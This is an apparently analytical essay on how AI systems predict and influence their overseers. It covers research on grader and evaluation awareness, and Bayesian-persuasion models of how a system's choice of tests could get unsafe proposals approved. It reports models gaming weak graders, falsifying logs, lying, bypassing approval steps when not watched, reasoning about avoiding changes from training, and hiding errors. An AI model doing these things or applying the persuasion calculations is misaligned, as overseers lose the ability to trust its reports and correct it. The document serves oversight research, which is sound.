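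A high approval rate in code review can make predictions of reviewers' decisions look better than they are. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) used simple statistical models to predict whether a project's maintainers would accept a proposed change. The best model was right 92.0% of the time, but always predicting acceptance was right 91.8% of the time. The model did do better than chance at telling the two outcomes apart, ranking an accepted change above a rejected one 68% of the time. The lengths of the title and description were among its most useful predictors, ahead of most measures of the change's size. A language model that could read the code might do considerably better.

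### How an AI system's position differs

A system in training repeatedly receives scores on its own attempts, unlike most of the models in these studies. Park and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much such feedback might add. Their smaller model scored 69.0% with interviews and surveys before it trained on other participants' answers to the test questions, and 75.2% afterwards. When it trained with only demographics, it reached 62.2%, about three points better than always choosing the most common answer. Feedback seems to help much less when the model has little information about the person it is predicting.

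An AI system under human oversight usually cannot identify the person scoring it, and without memory across sessions it cannot keep a record of one reviewer's habits. Training will therefore tend to teach it what its graders reward in general.

Difficulty predicting particular people limits a system more when its overseers differ more from each other. Developers write grading rules partly so that reviewers will agree, and if the rules work, predicting the average reviewer is nearly as good as predicting each one. A system may see these rules or infer them from its scores. If the grader is a program that always gives the same verdict on the same work, human inconsistency does not limit prediction.

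A system can also learn about a reviewer within a session. A coding agent's input includes which requests its user has just approved or rejected, much as Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier choices. If the product keeps notes about its users between sessions, the agent can use those too.

The training that turns a language model into an assistant may make it worse at predicting ordinary people. Binz and colleagues found this effect in all three model families they tested. It was small but grew across successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The study's participants were not judging AI systems, so a model that got worse at predicting them could still have become better at predicting the people who score it.

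### How well systems probably predict their overseers now

Current systems can probably predict automated graders, and reviewers who follow clear rules, quite well on the kinds of task the systems trained on. The best models may predict the average verdict of human reviewers on familiar work about as well as another reviewer would. They are probably much worse at predicting how a particular manager will react to unusual evidence before a release decision. Guessing that he will react like others in his job may be nearly as accurate as the model's prediction. Even an accurate prediction can be useless if the system misjudges what a test is for.

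These estimates are indirect because none of these studies measured how well an AI system predicts its own overseers. Researchers could measure this by having reviewers judge the same work twice, some weeks apart, and then comparing the system's accuracy with the reviewers' own consistency and with the accuracy of always guessing approval. They would need a lot of data because rejections can be rare, as they are for commands in Claude Code.

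These studies also did not test whether a system can predict how an overseer's verdict would change if the system presented the same work differently. Steering an overseer's verdict depends more directly on this ability, and a system could be poor at it even if it predicts verdicts on ordinary submissions well.

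## Whether behaviour depends on what the system thinks its overseers want

An AI system may predict what its overseers want without those predictions affecting what it does. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change what the system believes about its overseers and see whether its behaviour changes. A belief here means only something inside the system that its behaviour can depend on, such as an expectation that a grader prefers short answers.

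Researchers have tried to change a model's beliefs about what its overseers want by altering its internal activity, by training it on invented documents about its grader, and by adding a sentence to its prompt.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Between reading a prompt and writing an answer, a language model processes the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to brain activity. Activations can contain information that the model never writes down.

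A probe tests for one idea in the activations, like the detector that Heidari and colleagues built. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one underlying model with different safeguards, describes probes for grader awareness. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model.) Anthropic compared the activations for a short phrase about an assistant writing code with those for a version which added that somebody would grade the code. The difference gives a direction, and the probe's score shows how closely the activations in a training transcript point that way.

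A probe built by comparing two prompts picks up every difference between them, including any the researchers didn't intend. Anthropic built one of its probes for evaluation awareness by comparing a simulated test conversation with an ordinary one. Outside researchers found that altering the direction this probe identifies may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and Anthropic has seen the same effect in some of its own experiments.

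A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activation in words instead of giving a score. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two copies of the model they studied. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and reconstructs the activation from it. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy.

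A description can score well without being true, or even readable. The team keeps the descriptions readable largely by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text. The descriptions still contain false details. Given a passage about a dynasty, for example, the tool might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, though, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true.

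The descriptions have some connection to what the model does next. In one experiment, Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the autoencoder's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

It is harder to check whether a model suspects a test, because there is no known right answer to compare against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only confirm that their measure of evaluation awareness changes as expected. It is higher in tests than in real use, and it falls once researchers rewrite a test to be more realistic.

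The tools also give different results. Anthropic compared them on its automated audits of Mythos 5, in which another AI model invents situations and looks for misconduct. After each audit, it also asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. The correlations between the autoencoder's scores, the probes' scores and these answers were positive but small. The probes scored audits based on real coding sessions about the same as real use, while the other two methods scored them clearly higher. Anthropic suggests that there may be several kinds of evaluation awareness, or that some of the measurements are poor.

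### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. An internal monitor found unstated awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes the company sampled. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as related to its own results. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the model's tendency to reason about grading seemed to have only modest effects on its behaviour, but the company considered the trend worth watching.

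The Mythos 5 analysis, published in June, used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released, and Anthropic cautions that the final model could give significantly different results. The analysis covered only the coding tasks used in training, which the company had already sorted by the risk that a model could raise its reward by exploiting an AI grader.

For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens (words or pieces of words) from the model's own text and had the autoencoder describe the activations there. If any description mentioned grading, a Claude model read it alongside the transcript and a summary of the task, then decided whether it showed grader awareness and, if so, which kind. Awareness is passive, or "nominal" in Anthropic's terms, when the model being studied only recognises that a grader exists, and exploitative when it considers how the grader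 will interpret what it does.

Most of the awareness was passive, and the model almost never mentioned it in writing. Passive and exploitative awareness were both considerably more common in the high-risk tasks, and the exploitative kind appeared almost only there. In one example, the model's visible reasoning presented a choice as ordinary good engineering, while the autoencoder described reasoning that had to look like good engineering and not like an attempt to match the grader.

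Probes work differently from autoencoders, so their support for these findings is useful. The probes gave higher scores to high-risk tasks than to low-risk ones and, among the high-risk tasks, to the transcripts that the autoencoder had picked out. A third tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into a fixed set of features. It showed no usable sign of grader awareness, and Anthropic suspects that the idea is too complex for a single feature to capture.

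Grader awareness increased in the high-risk tasks during training, with passive awareness rising more than exploitative awareness. A separate monitor that read only the chain of thought checked for references to guidelines that the task did not contain. It also detected an increase, but flagged far fewer episodes than the autoencoder did. If the autoencoder was roughly right, a developer who relied on the chain of thought would have seen the trend but badly underestimated how common grader awareness was.

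### What changed when Anthropic suppressed it

Grader awareness could be common in training without affecting what a model does. To test for an effect, Anthropic suppressed the representation by subtracting a little of the grader-awareness direction from the model's activations while it worked. The researchers kept the change small enough that output quality hardly suffered. For comparison, they also subtracted an unrelated direction, taken from two sentences about a train arriving and leaving.

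The researchers counted three habits that they believed graders had encouraged. The model often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, and announced that it was following the user's instructions. All three became less common when the researchers suppressed grader awareness. The model's reward also fell, especially when they used the most specific direction, which came from a phrase about a coding style that exploits an AI judge. The researchers did not measure other effects precisely, but the model seemed to solve its tasks in much the same way.

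Anthropic calls these effects primarily superficial. They still matter for oversight, because a person reviewing an agent's work often has little to rely on besides the agent's own remarks. A remark such as "this was a judgement call, please check it" helps a reviewer decide where to look. If the agent has learned to make such remarks because graders like them, they are a less reliable guide to where it is actually unsure.

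Grader awareness was much less common in transcripts of Anthropic's staff using the model for their own work, so a habit that depends on it might fade once the model is in use. To test this, the researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real requests. The habits became less common and the reward dropped, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so the habits must also depend on other features of the training prompts.

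More seriously, grader awareness may teach a model to exploit the literal wording of its instructions in general. Anthropic has no direct evidence for or against this, but expects that such a tendency would have shown up in its alignment tests unless the model recognised them as tests. Researchers could test this directly by strengthening the representation instead of suppressing it, and checking whether the model cheats more.

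Anthropic also suppressed evaluation awareness in 200 audit scenarios, chosen partly because the model often mentioned being tested in them. Of the three directions it tried, one gave a clear result. This direction was based on descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed, and with it the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. The largest increases were in accepting authorisation the model could not verify and in bypassing approval steps. Power-seeking and self-preservation stayed rare.

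In the transcripts that changed most, the model often still identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer. Recognising a test may therefore affect whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one. However, suppressing directions with no relevant meaning sometimes raised misbehaviour about as much, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way. The other two directions had smaller and less consistent effects.

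Earlier work at Apollo Research was consistent with this. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour increased when evaluation awareness was removed and decreased when it was added.

If training has given the model a habit of doing what graders like, the model can please a grader without representing one, so suppressing the representation would leave the habit in place. Suppression also cannot show what the model would do if it expected the grader to want something else.

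### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues studied reward-seeking, in which a system's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To do this, they changed what the model believed its grader wanted. A reward-seeking system might want approval for its own sake or to protect another aim, for example by avoiding retraining. Their experiment does not distinguish between these motives.

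The team trained the model further on invented academic papers, news articles and textbooks, all written as though a chosen fact about the grader were true. This method is called synthetic document finetuning. Telling the model in its prompt what the grader likes, as the toy experiment with odd and even numbers did, would have been simplest, but models may not treat a prompt's claims as true.

They began with harmless choices of coding style. In Python, a programmer can often build a list either with a for-loop, which takes several lines, or with a list comprehension, which takes one. Suppose the documents say graders reward comprehensions, and the model starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too, or reading so much about comprehensions may simply have made it more likely to write them.

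To separate these explanations, the team gave the grader a rival. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops. Another copy of the same model learned the reverse. Both copies read about both styles and both authorities, and they differ only in who wants what. The team then gave the copies the same tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions. For any feature *f*, the measure is:

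grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the rival does not − rate of *f* when the rival prefers *f* and the grader does not

Here are some invented rates, with comprehensions as the feature:

| Imaginary model | Copy 1: grader wants comprehensions, leadership wants loops | Copy 2: the reverse | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Follows the leadership | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
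| Ignores both | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Ignores both almost entirely, but loves comprehensions | 90% | 85% | +5 points |

The last row shows why one copy is not enough. The first copy does what the grader wants 90% of the time, but the second shows that the first would have done nearly the same anyway.

A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may be influenced by neither authority or equally by both. Comparing several pairs of authorities helps. The team used the user, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European Union regulation that should have little influence on the model.

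The experiment used checkpoints from the o3 training run described earlier, in which metagaming had increased. After reading the documents, the checkpoints often did what the grader preferred, even when this went against what users or developers explicitly wanted. The average grader gap trended upwards from early to late checkpoints. The gap between pairs of authorities that did not include the grader stayed small and changed much less. The training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

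The team next replaced coding style with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, then finds it cannot finish the task without it. The early checkpoint behaved similarly whichever belief it had learned, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The log-falsification test showed the same pattern.

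These checkpoints all came from a single run, before safety training, so the result does not automatically apply to the o3 that people used. The method could help explain why the released o3 almost stopped falsifying logs, because an honest model should stay honest in both copies, regardless of how the documents describe the grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only what a model believes graders reward.

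### Checking that the gap measures the right thing

Nobody knows how reward-seeking o3 is, so the team tested the method on models whose tendencies they knew more about. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models to reward-hack, or earn high scores in ways the developers did not intend. The one based on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, had an average grader gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The other, based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned the hacking less deeply.

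The team also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority every time.

The gap started at 33 points, even though nobody had trained that model to hack. The model may already have been somewhat reward-seeking, or documents about graders may influence a model more than documents about anybody else. A gap of 33 points is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Changes in the gap between checkpoints given the same documents are better evidence, and the o3 result is a change of this kind.

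Reward-hacking and reward-seeking can also occur separately. A model may cheat out of a narrow habit, without any view about its grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well for as long as it expects good behaviour to score highest.

The o3 result looks more worrying than Anthropic's because it concerns honesty, not just presentation. The two results are compatible. They come from different models at different stages of training, and Anthropic weakened the model's thoughts of a grader, whereas Højmark and colleagues replaced one belief about the grader with its opposite. A model could stay honest when it isn't thinking about graders, but lie if it became convinced that graders reward lying.

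### When the system misjudges the test

In a recent OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models had lower success rates in safety tests than in real use. They studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond, and compared decisions that depended on a comparable distinction in the two settings. The result runs against the assumption in most work on evaluation awareness that a model which recognises a test will behave better in it.

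The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. This alone doesn't show that the wrong ideas caused the gap, which could be partly due to the tests being harder than the real situations. So Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective shifted the success rate substantially, and telling them an incorrect one shifted it substantially in the opposite direction.

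*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, which examined chains of thought from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, found a similar result. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. A measure that counts both as "evaluation awareness" would hide most of this difference.

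In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 found a prescription for the blood thinner warfarin at ten times the normal dose. A machine was due to dispense it automatically, with no pharmacist on duty. The model called the situation a classic safety test and tried to work out which behaviour would be scored as correct. It decided that the test probably rewarded raising the alarm without interfering in clinical matters, and planned to do that. This might have been the right decision in a real hospital too, but the model based it partly on a guess about the scoring. With a different guess, it might have cancelled the prescription or done nothing.

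A mistaken model of the overseer can therefore distort a test as badly as an accurate one. Suppose that an agent stops at a safety warning 95% of the time when it recognises a safety test, but only 50% of the time when it thinks the test measures persistence. In real use it stops 92% of the time. If it misreads 30% of the safety tests, it scores 81.5% (0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50). If the next version misreads only 5% of them but behaves the same in real use, it scores about 93%. To the developer, this looks like an 11-point improvement in safety.

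The error can also make a system look safer than it is. An agent that mistakes every unusual task for a safety test might stop at 95% of the warnings in testing but at far fewer in ordinary work, where nothing looks like a test. In both cases the score depends partly on how well the agent guesses what its overseers want. Making the purpose of each test clearer would remove the mistakes, but it would also give the agent better information about what its overseers reward.

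These findings seem to conflict with Hobbhahn's, in which models behaved better when they were aware of being tested. This may be because the models in those earlier tests could easily tell what the testers were looking for. A model that recognises a test will tend to look better than it is if it guesses the test's purpose correctly, but may look worse if it guesses wrongly.

Hsu and Arnesen's result is mildly reassuring about the six models they studied, because the tests did not make those models look safer than they were in comparable real use. It is less reassuring about future models, which may guess better.

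### The newest Claude models

A small experiment in November 2026 suggested that Claude Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a honeypot, a task built to contain a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line added to the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

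The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task. peralice chose the line because it seemed the most revealing of several from earlier work, and calls the results very tentative. peralice had described the model as paranoid in the post's original title, but dropped that title after a reader's comment.

This result can be reconciled with OpenAI's finding that announcing a test changes little, because the extra line also hinted at what the test measured. Naming the objective was what mattered in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. Fable 5.1 received the same hint and made little use of it, so the effect depends on the model as well as the wording.

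Fable 5.2 also did well on a larger set of such tasks that peralice's group is developing. It cheated in about 10% of attempts on average, and almost never in most of the tasks, while the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, though one ordinary task is weak evidence for this. If the conclusion is right, a developer who relied on honeypots would have seen a large improvement in honesty when the model had mostly become better at recognising honeypots.

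Anthropic's own figures also suggest that Claude Mythos 5.2 has more evaluation awareness than earlier models. The company used an AI investigator with access to the model's internal activity to review transcripts of its automated audits, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and that this was linked to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

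By that definition, being tested influenced what the model did in more than two fifths of the audits. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how. The model might have refused a harmful request that it would otherwise have accepted, which would make the audit misleading. It might also have just added a remark that the scenario seemed artificial, which would hardly matter. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may mention that it suspects a test but should behave the same whether or not it is being tested. A model that met this standard could recognise every test and still produce trustworthy results, so the size of the change in behaviour is the more important number.

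That change is difficult to measure in the situations that matter most. Models are least suspicious of audits that start from real coding sessions, but nobody has a collection of real sessions in which a model discovers that another model is plotting against its developers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed more evaluation awareness in stranger scenarios, by every measure it tried. It pointed out that a model's behaviour in such an audit is still a fair guide to its behaviour in a real emergency of that kind, provided it would suspect the emergency was a test too. The audit is misleading if the model would take the real emergency seriously. Anthropic could not tell which is the case, because it had no reliable source of real transcripts with such high stakes.

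Some recent models also reason about what training will do to them. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) cites two reports of this. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how its reinforcement-learning method strengthens some behaviours over others, and Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 considered, without prompting, how its actions in training could shape its later behaviour. A system that reasons this way could follow its grader's preferences to avoid being changed, and this form of reward-seeking would be the hardest to train away. Neither report establishes that a model has acted on its reasoning for this purpose.

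## How accurate prediction becomes influence over decisions

A system that predicts its overseer well can influence her decisions by choosing what she finds out. Economists study the same situation between people and call it Bayesian persuasion. A sender decides what information a receiver will get, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. "Bayesian" means that the receiver draws the correct conclusions from whatever she learns, so the sender cannot fool her, though it can still gain a great deal.

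### Persuading an overseer who makes no mistakes

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He must report everything his investigation finds, but he chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to question. The judge acquits everyone if he investigates nothing, and convicts 30% if he establishes the truth in every case. If he designs the investigation to maximize convictions, she convicts 60%, even though she knows how he designed it and why.

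Suppose an AI system submits 100 proposals, of which 30 are safe, and its overseer approves a proposal when she is at least 50% confident that it is safe. The system reports every test result truthfully, but it also chooses the tests, and it picks ones that all 30 safe proposals and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass. The overseer knows that half of the 60 passing proposals are safe, so she is exactly 50% confident in each and approves them all, including the 30 unsafe ones. She rejects the other 40, which are certainly unsafe.

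No other choice of tests would get more approvals. At least half of the proposals she approves must be safe, and only 30 are safe, so she can approve at most 60. In general, if she requires a confidence of *t* to approve a proposal, the system can get at most 30/*t* approvals. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers that limit from 60 to about 33.

The overseer decides correctly in 70 of the 100 cases, approving 30 safe proposals and rejecting 40 unsafe ones. She would have been right as often if she had rejected every proposal unread, so she gets no benefit from these tests. With full information, she would have been right in all 100 cases.

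To get this result, the system needs an accurate model of its overseer. If it designs its tests for a threshold of 50% and she requires 55%, she rejects everything. If it designs them for 90% when 50% would have been enough, it gives up about 27 approvals.

The system gains nothing by persuading an overseer who would approve anyway. With a threshold of 25%, she would approve all 100 proposals without seeing a test, so the system would do best to tell her nothing. Claude Code users may be close to this position, since they approve nearly every request to run a single command. They reject plans much more often, so an agent would have more to gain from influencing those decisions.

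### A threshold that varies

Some reviewers are stricter than others, and the same reviewer may be stricter about some decisions than about others. An approval threshold of 50% means that the reviewer considers approving an unsafe proposal as bad as rejecting a safe one. At 90%, she considers it nine times as bad. Suppose that the threshold for each proposal is drawn uniformly at random between 50% and 90%.

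If the system sees the threshold each time, it can match its tests to it and get the maximum approval rate, 0.3/*t*. The average of this rate over all thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 is:

(0.3 ÷ 0.4) × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.75 × 0.588 ≈ 0.44

The overseer therefore approves about 44% of all proposals, including the 30% that are safe and about 14% that are unsafe.

If the system cannot see the threshold, it has to decide how confident a pass should make her without knowing how confident she needs to be. Stricter tests let fewer proposals through, but a pass is then more likely to satisfy her. For 100 proposals, the options look like this:

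| Confidence that a pass gives her | Proposals that pass | Unsafe proposals that pass | Chance that a pass meets her threshold | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 30.0 | 0% | 0 |
| 60% | 50.0 | 20.0 | 25% | 12.5 |
| 70% | 42.9 | 12.9 | 50% | 21.4 |
| 80% | 37.5 | 7.5 | 75% | 28.1 |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 | 100% | 33.3 |
| 100% | 30.0 | 0 | 100% | 30.0 |

The system does best at 90%, where the overseer approves about 33% of proposals and only about 3% of all proposals are both unsafe and approved. Tests with several grades of result would not help, which follows from Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method. The method plots the chance of approval against the receiver's confidence, then joins points on the curve with straight lines. The highest chance of approval the sender can achieve is the highest point any such line reaches at the receiver's starting confidence, here 30%. The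 best line runs from 0% confidence to 90%, and its height at 30% is one third.

Hiding the threshold thus removes more than three quarters of the unsafe approvals and none of the safe ones. The benefit would be much smaller if strict decisions were rare. Suppose the threshold is 50% nine times out of ten and 90% otherwise. The system then gets the most approvals by designing its tests for the 50% threshold. It gets 54 approvals per 100 proposals, 27 of them unsafe. It would switch to tests designed for the 90% threshold only if that threshold applied more than four times in nine.

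The calculations assume that the system fixes its way of testing in advance and that the overseer knows what it is. They also assume that both sides know that 30% of proposals are safe, that the overseer has no other information, and that her threshold does not depend on the particular proposal. It also matters that the threshold is drawn afresh each time, because otherwise the system could work it out from her decisions.

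A trained model only partly fits the first assumption. Its internal settings stay the same between updates, so its reporting habits may be fairly stable, but nobody can give the overseer a full description of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, with a perfectly rational receiver, a sender who cannot commit to a rule never does better than one who can. The 60% approval rate is therefore the maximum for an overseer who reasons perfectly, but a real overseer could approve more. For example, an overseer who took every pass as proof of safety would approve all 100 proposals if the system chose tests that every proposal passes.

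The system would gain nothing by asking the overseer how strict she is. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) shows that, in a class of yes-or-no decisions that includes this one, a sender who tailors information to what the receiver says about herself can achieve nothing that a single rule for all receivers could not. This is because the receiver can give whichever answer gets her the most useful information. To get from 33% of proposals towards 44%, the system would have to predict her threshold from something other than her strategic answers.

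### Checks that the system does not control

An overseer can also look for evidence herself. In the first example, a pass leaves her exactly undecided, so even a little more information would help her, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out. Suppose her own check catches 20% of unsafe proposals and never flags a safe one. If the system's tests stay the same, her check catches 6 of the 30 unsafe proposals that pass them, and the other 24 get through.

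A system that knows about the check can compensate by making its own tests less strict, so that 37.5 unsafe proposals pass them on average instead of 30. The check catches 7.5 of these, which leaves 30, and the overseer again approves 60 proposals, half of them unsafe. In this example, a check that the system can predict does not help her unless it catches more than 57% of unsafe proposals. Above that rate the system cannot fully compensate, because fewer than 30 unsafe proposals would get past the check even if all 70 passed the system's own tests. The 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* discusses this kind of loss of independence.

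The system might be able to allow for the check without seeing it. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) considers a receiver who consults a private source before making a yes-or-no decision. The sender knows the truth in each case and sees what the receiver decides, but never sees what the source told her. The sender first tries out different reports, gradually learns from changes in the receiver's decisions what the source reveals, and then settles on one reporting rule.

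Vurankaya and Topcu prove a limit on this sender's average loss per decision, compared with a sender who understood the source from the start. The limit shrinks as decisions accumulate, but cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many decisions. The method also requires the source to always work in the same way, which would not hold if an overseer kept changing her checks. The sender must already know what the receiver values, and the final calculation can take impractically long.

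### People who see only part of what happened

In training, people often compare or score a system's work instead of approving it, and they may see only part of that work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who compares two attempts at a task, forms a belief about what happened in each, and tends to prefer the one she believes went better. The training method treats her preferences as though she had seen everything. Given enough comparisons, it favours the system whose work looks best to her, even if another system's work is better.

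Lang and colleagues separately measure how much the person overestimates and underestimates a system's work on average. They then compare the system that looks best to her with one that is best by her real standards. In deceptive inflation, she overestimates the first system more than the second, and the first looks better to her. In overjustification, she underestimates the first system less than the second, but its work is worse because it gave something up to make a good impression.

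Their main theorem covers cases where what the person sees depends only on what happened, not on random noise. If the best-looking system looks better than the truly best one but is actually worse, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide the error message if the installation fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user scores a visible failure −6 and leaving the software alone 0. If the log is empty, she cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install anything. Even if she thinks a hidden failure is 70% likely, she scores the empty log −4.2, so training rewards hiding the error. To prevent this, she would have to be certain that an empty log meant a failure, or penalise concealment itself. If she lowers the score for a hidden failure to −8, hiding scores worse than showing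 the error once she is more than 75% sure that an empty log means a failure.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message. A user who assumes that silence means the agent skipped the job will teach it to produce a long log that she would prefer not to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly one-hour meeting describing last week's work, when 15 minutes would have been enough and left time to discuss next steps.

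Developers could correct for some of this if they knew what the person believed. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small cases with a simulated person. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for her limited view found it in three cases. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because her feedback didn't contain enough information to determine what she wanted. If two outcomes always look the same to her, developers cannot tell from her ratings which one she prefers.

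Because people do not form a belief about every detail of what a system did, Lang and Forré propose modelling an evaluator's beliefs about a limited set of features that matter to her, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball. If developers know that she wrongly believed the robot had grasped the ball, they can treat her approval as approval of grasping the ball.

### Influence that nobody planned

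In a 2017 experiment that Lang and Forré describe, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. Training can reinforce such behaviour without the system intending to mislead anyone or having a model of the people watching.

The same process could affect the coding agent's summaries. Suppose that half of them happen to mention a doubt, and that reviewers approve 60% of changes when the summary mentions a doubt and 80% when it doesn't. If each round of training makes each kind of summary more common in proportion to its approval rate, the share without doubts rises from 50% to 57% after one round and to about 95% after ten. The agent doesn't have to work out why reviewers respond as they do or learn about any particular reviewer, because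 training reinforces whatever works on average.

Researchers have also seen this in language models. Wen and colleagues (2024) reported that models trained on human feedback misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' work. A replication of one of their experiments in a more realistic set-up, described earlier, did not find this effect. Williams and colleagues (2024) found that training models on user feedback could lead them to manipulate and deceive.

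These results concern what people believe about the work in front of them. It is harder for selection alone to train a model to have a lasting effect on its overseer, as when a reviewer stops opening files after months of reassuring summaries. If reviewers score each change as soon as they see it, training can favour a summary that reassures them at that moment, but it doesn't directly reward making them less careful next month.

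Choosing between AI systems by a score taken months after deployment could favor systems that influence their users. For example, a developer might choose between two versions of an agent by comparing how often users approve its work after three months. If both versions do equally good work but users of one have stopped checking it, that version will have the higher approval rate, and the developer will keep it. The developer will then have selected for an effect on users that nobody, including the system, aimed at.

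### Why a helpful assistant might withhold information

An overseer who discovers that an AI system has withheld information from her cannot conclude that it is working against her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that completely shared a person's goals would ever withhold information from her. They define observation interference as taking an action that gives the person less information than another available action with the same practical effects.

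Shared goals often lead to openness. In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, which scores 0. Because the assistant shares her goal, it turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures. She can then run the experiment only when the software works, which gains her half a point on average.

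But Emmons and colleagues also found reasons for such an assistant to interfere. It may know something it cannot tell her. Suppose she is choosing from a list of software versions and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it cannot message her, it helps her most by removing the incompatible versions from the list. It never needs to do this if it knows nothing that she doesn't, or if it can tell her what it knows.

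Whether this counts as withholding depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows only that some versions are missing, she has less information than the full list would give her. But if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one.

An assistant may also interfere to learn what its user wants. Suppose it needs to know whether she prefers machines built for graphics processing or ordinary ones, but only ordinary ones are available. It could make one look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. This goes beyond withholding information, because it gives her a false choice for the sake of better decisions later. The assistant doesn't need to do this if she can tell it her preferences.

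A further reason is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues assume that a person errs more often when two options are close in value. In their example, she chooses between two settings, one worth nothing and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7 points. She can learn the exact value from a manual. From a short summary, she learns only which setting is better, so she treats that one as worth 4. With one choice of error rate, she averages about 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because with the manual she sometimes learns that only 1 point is at stake and then chooses less reliably. In such cases, interference can help even if neither side knows anything the other doesn't.

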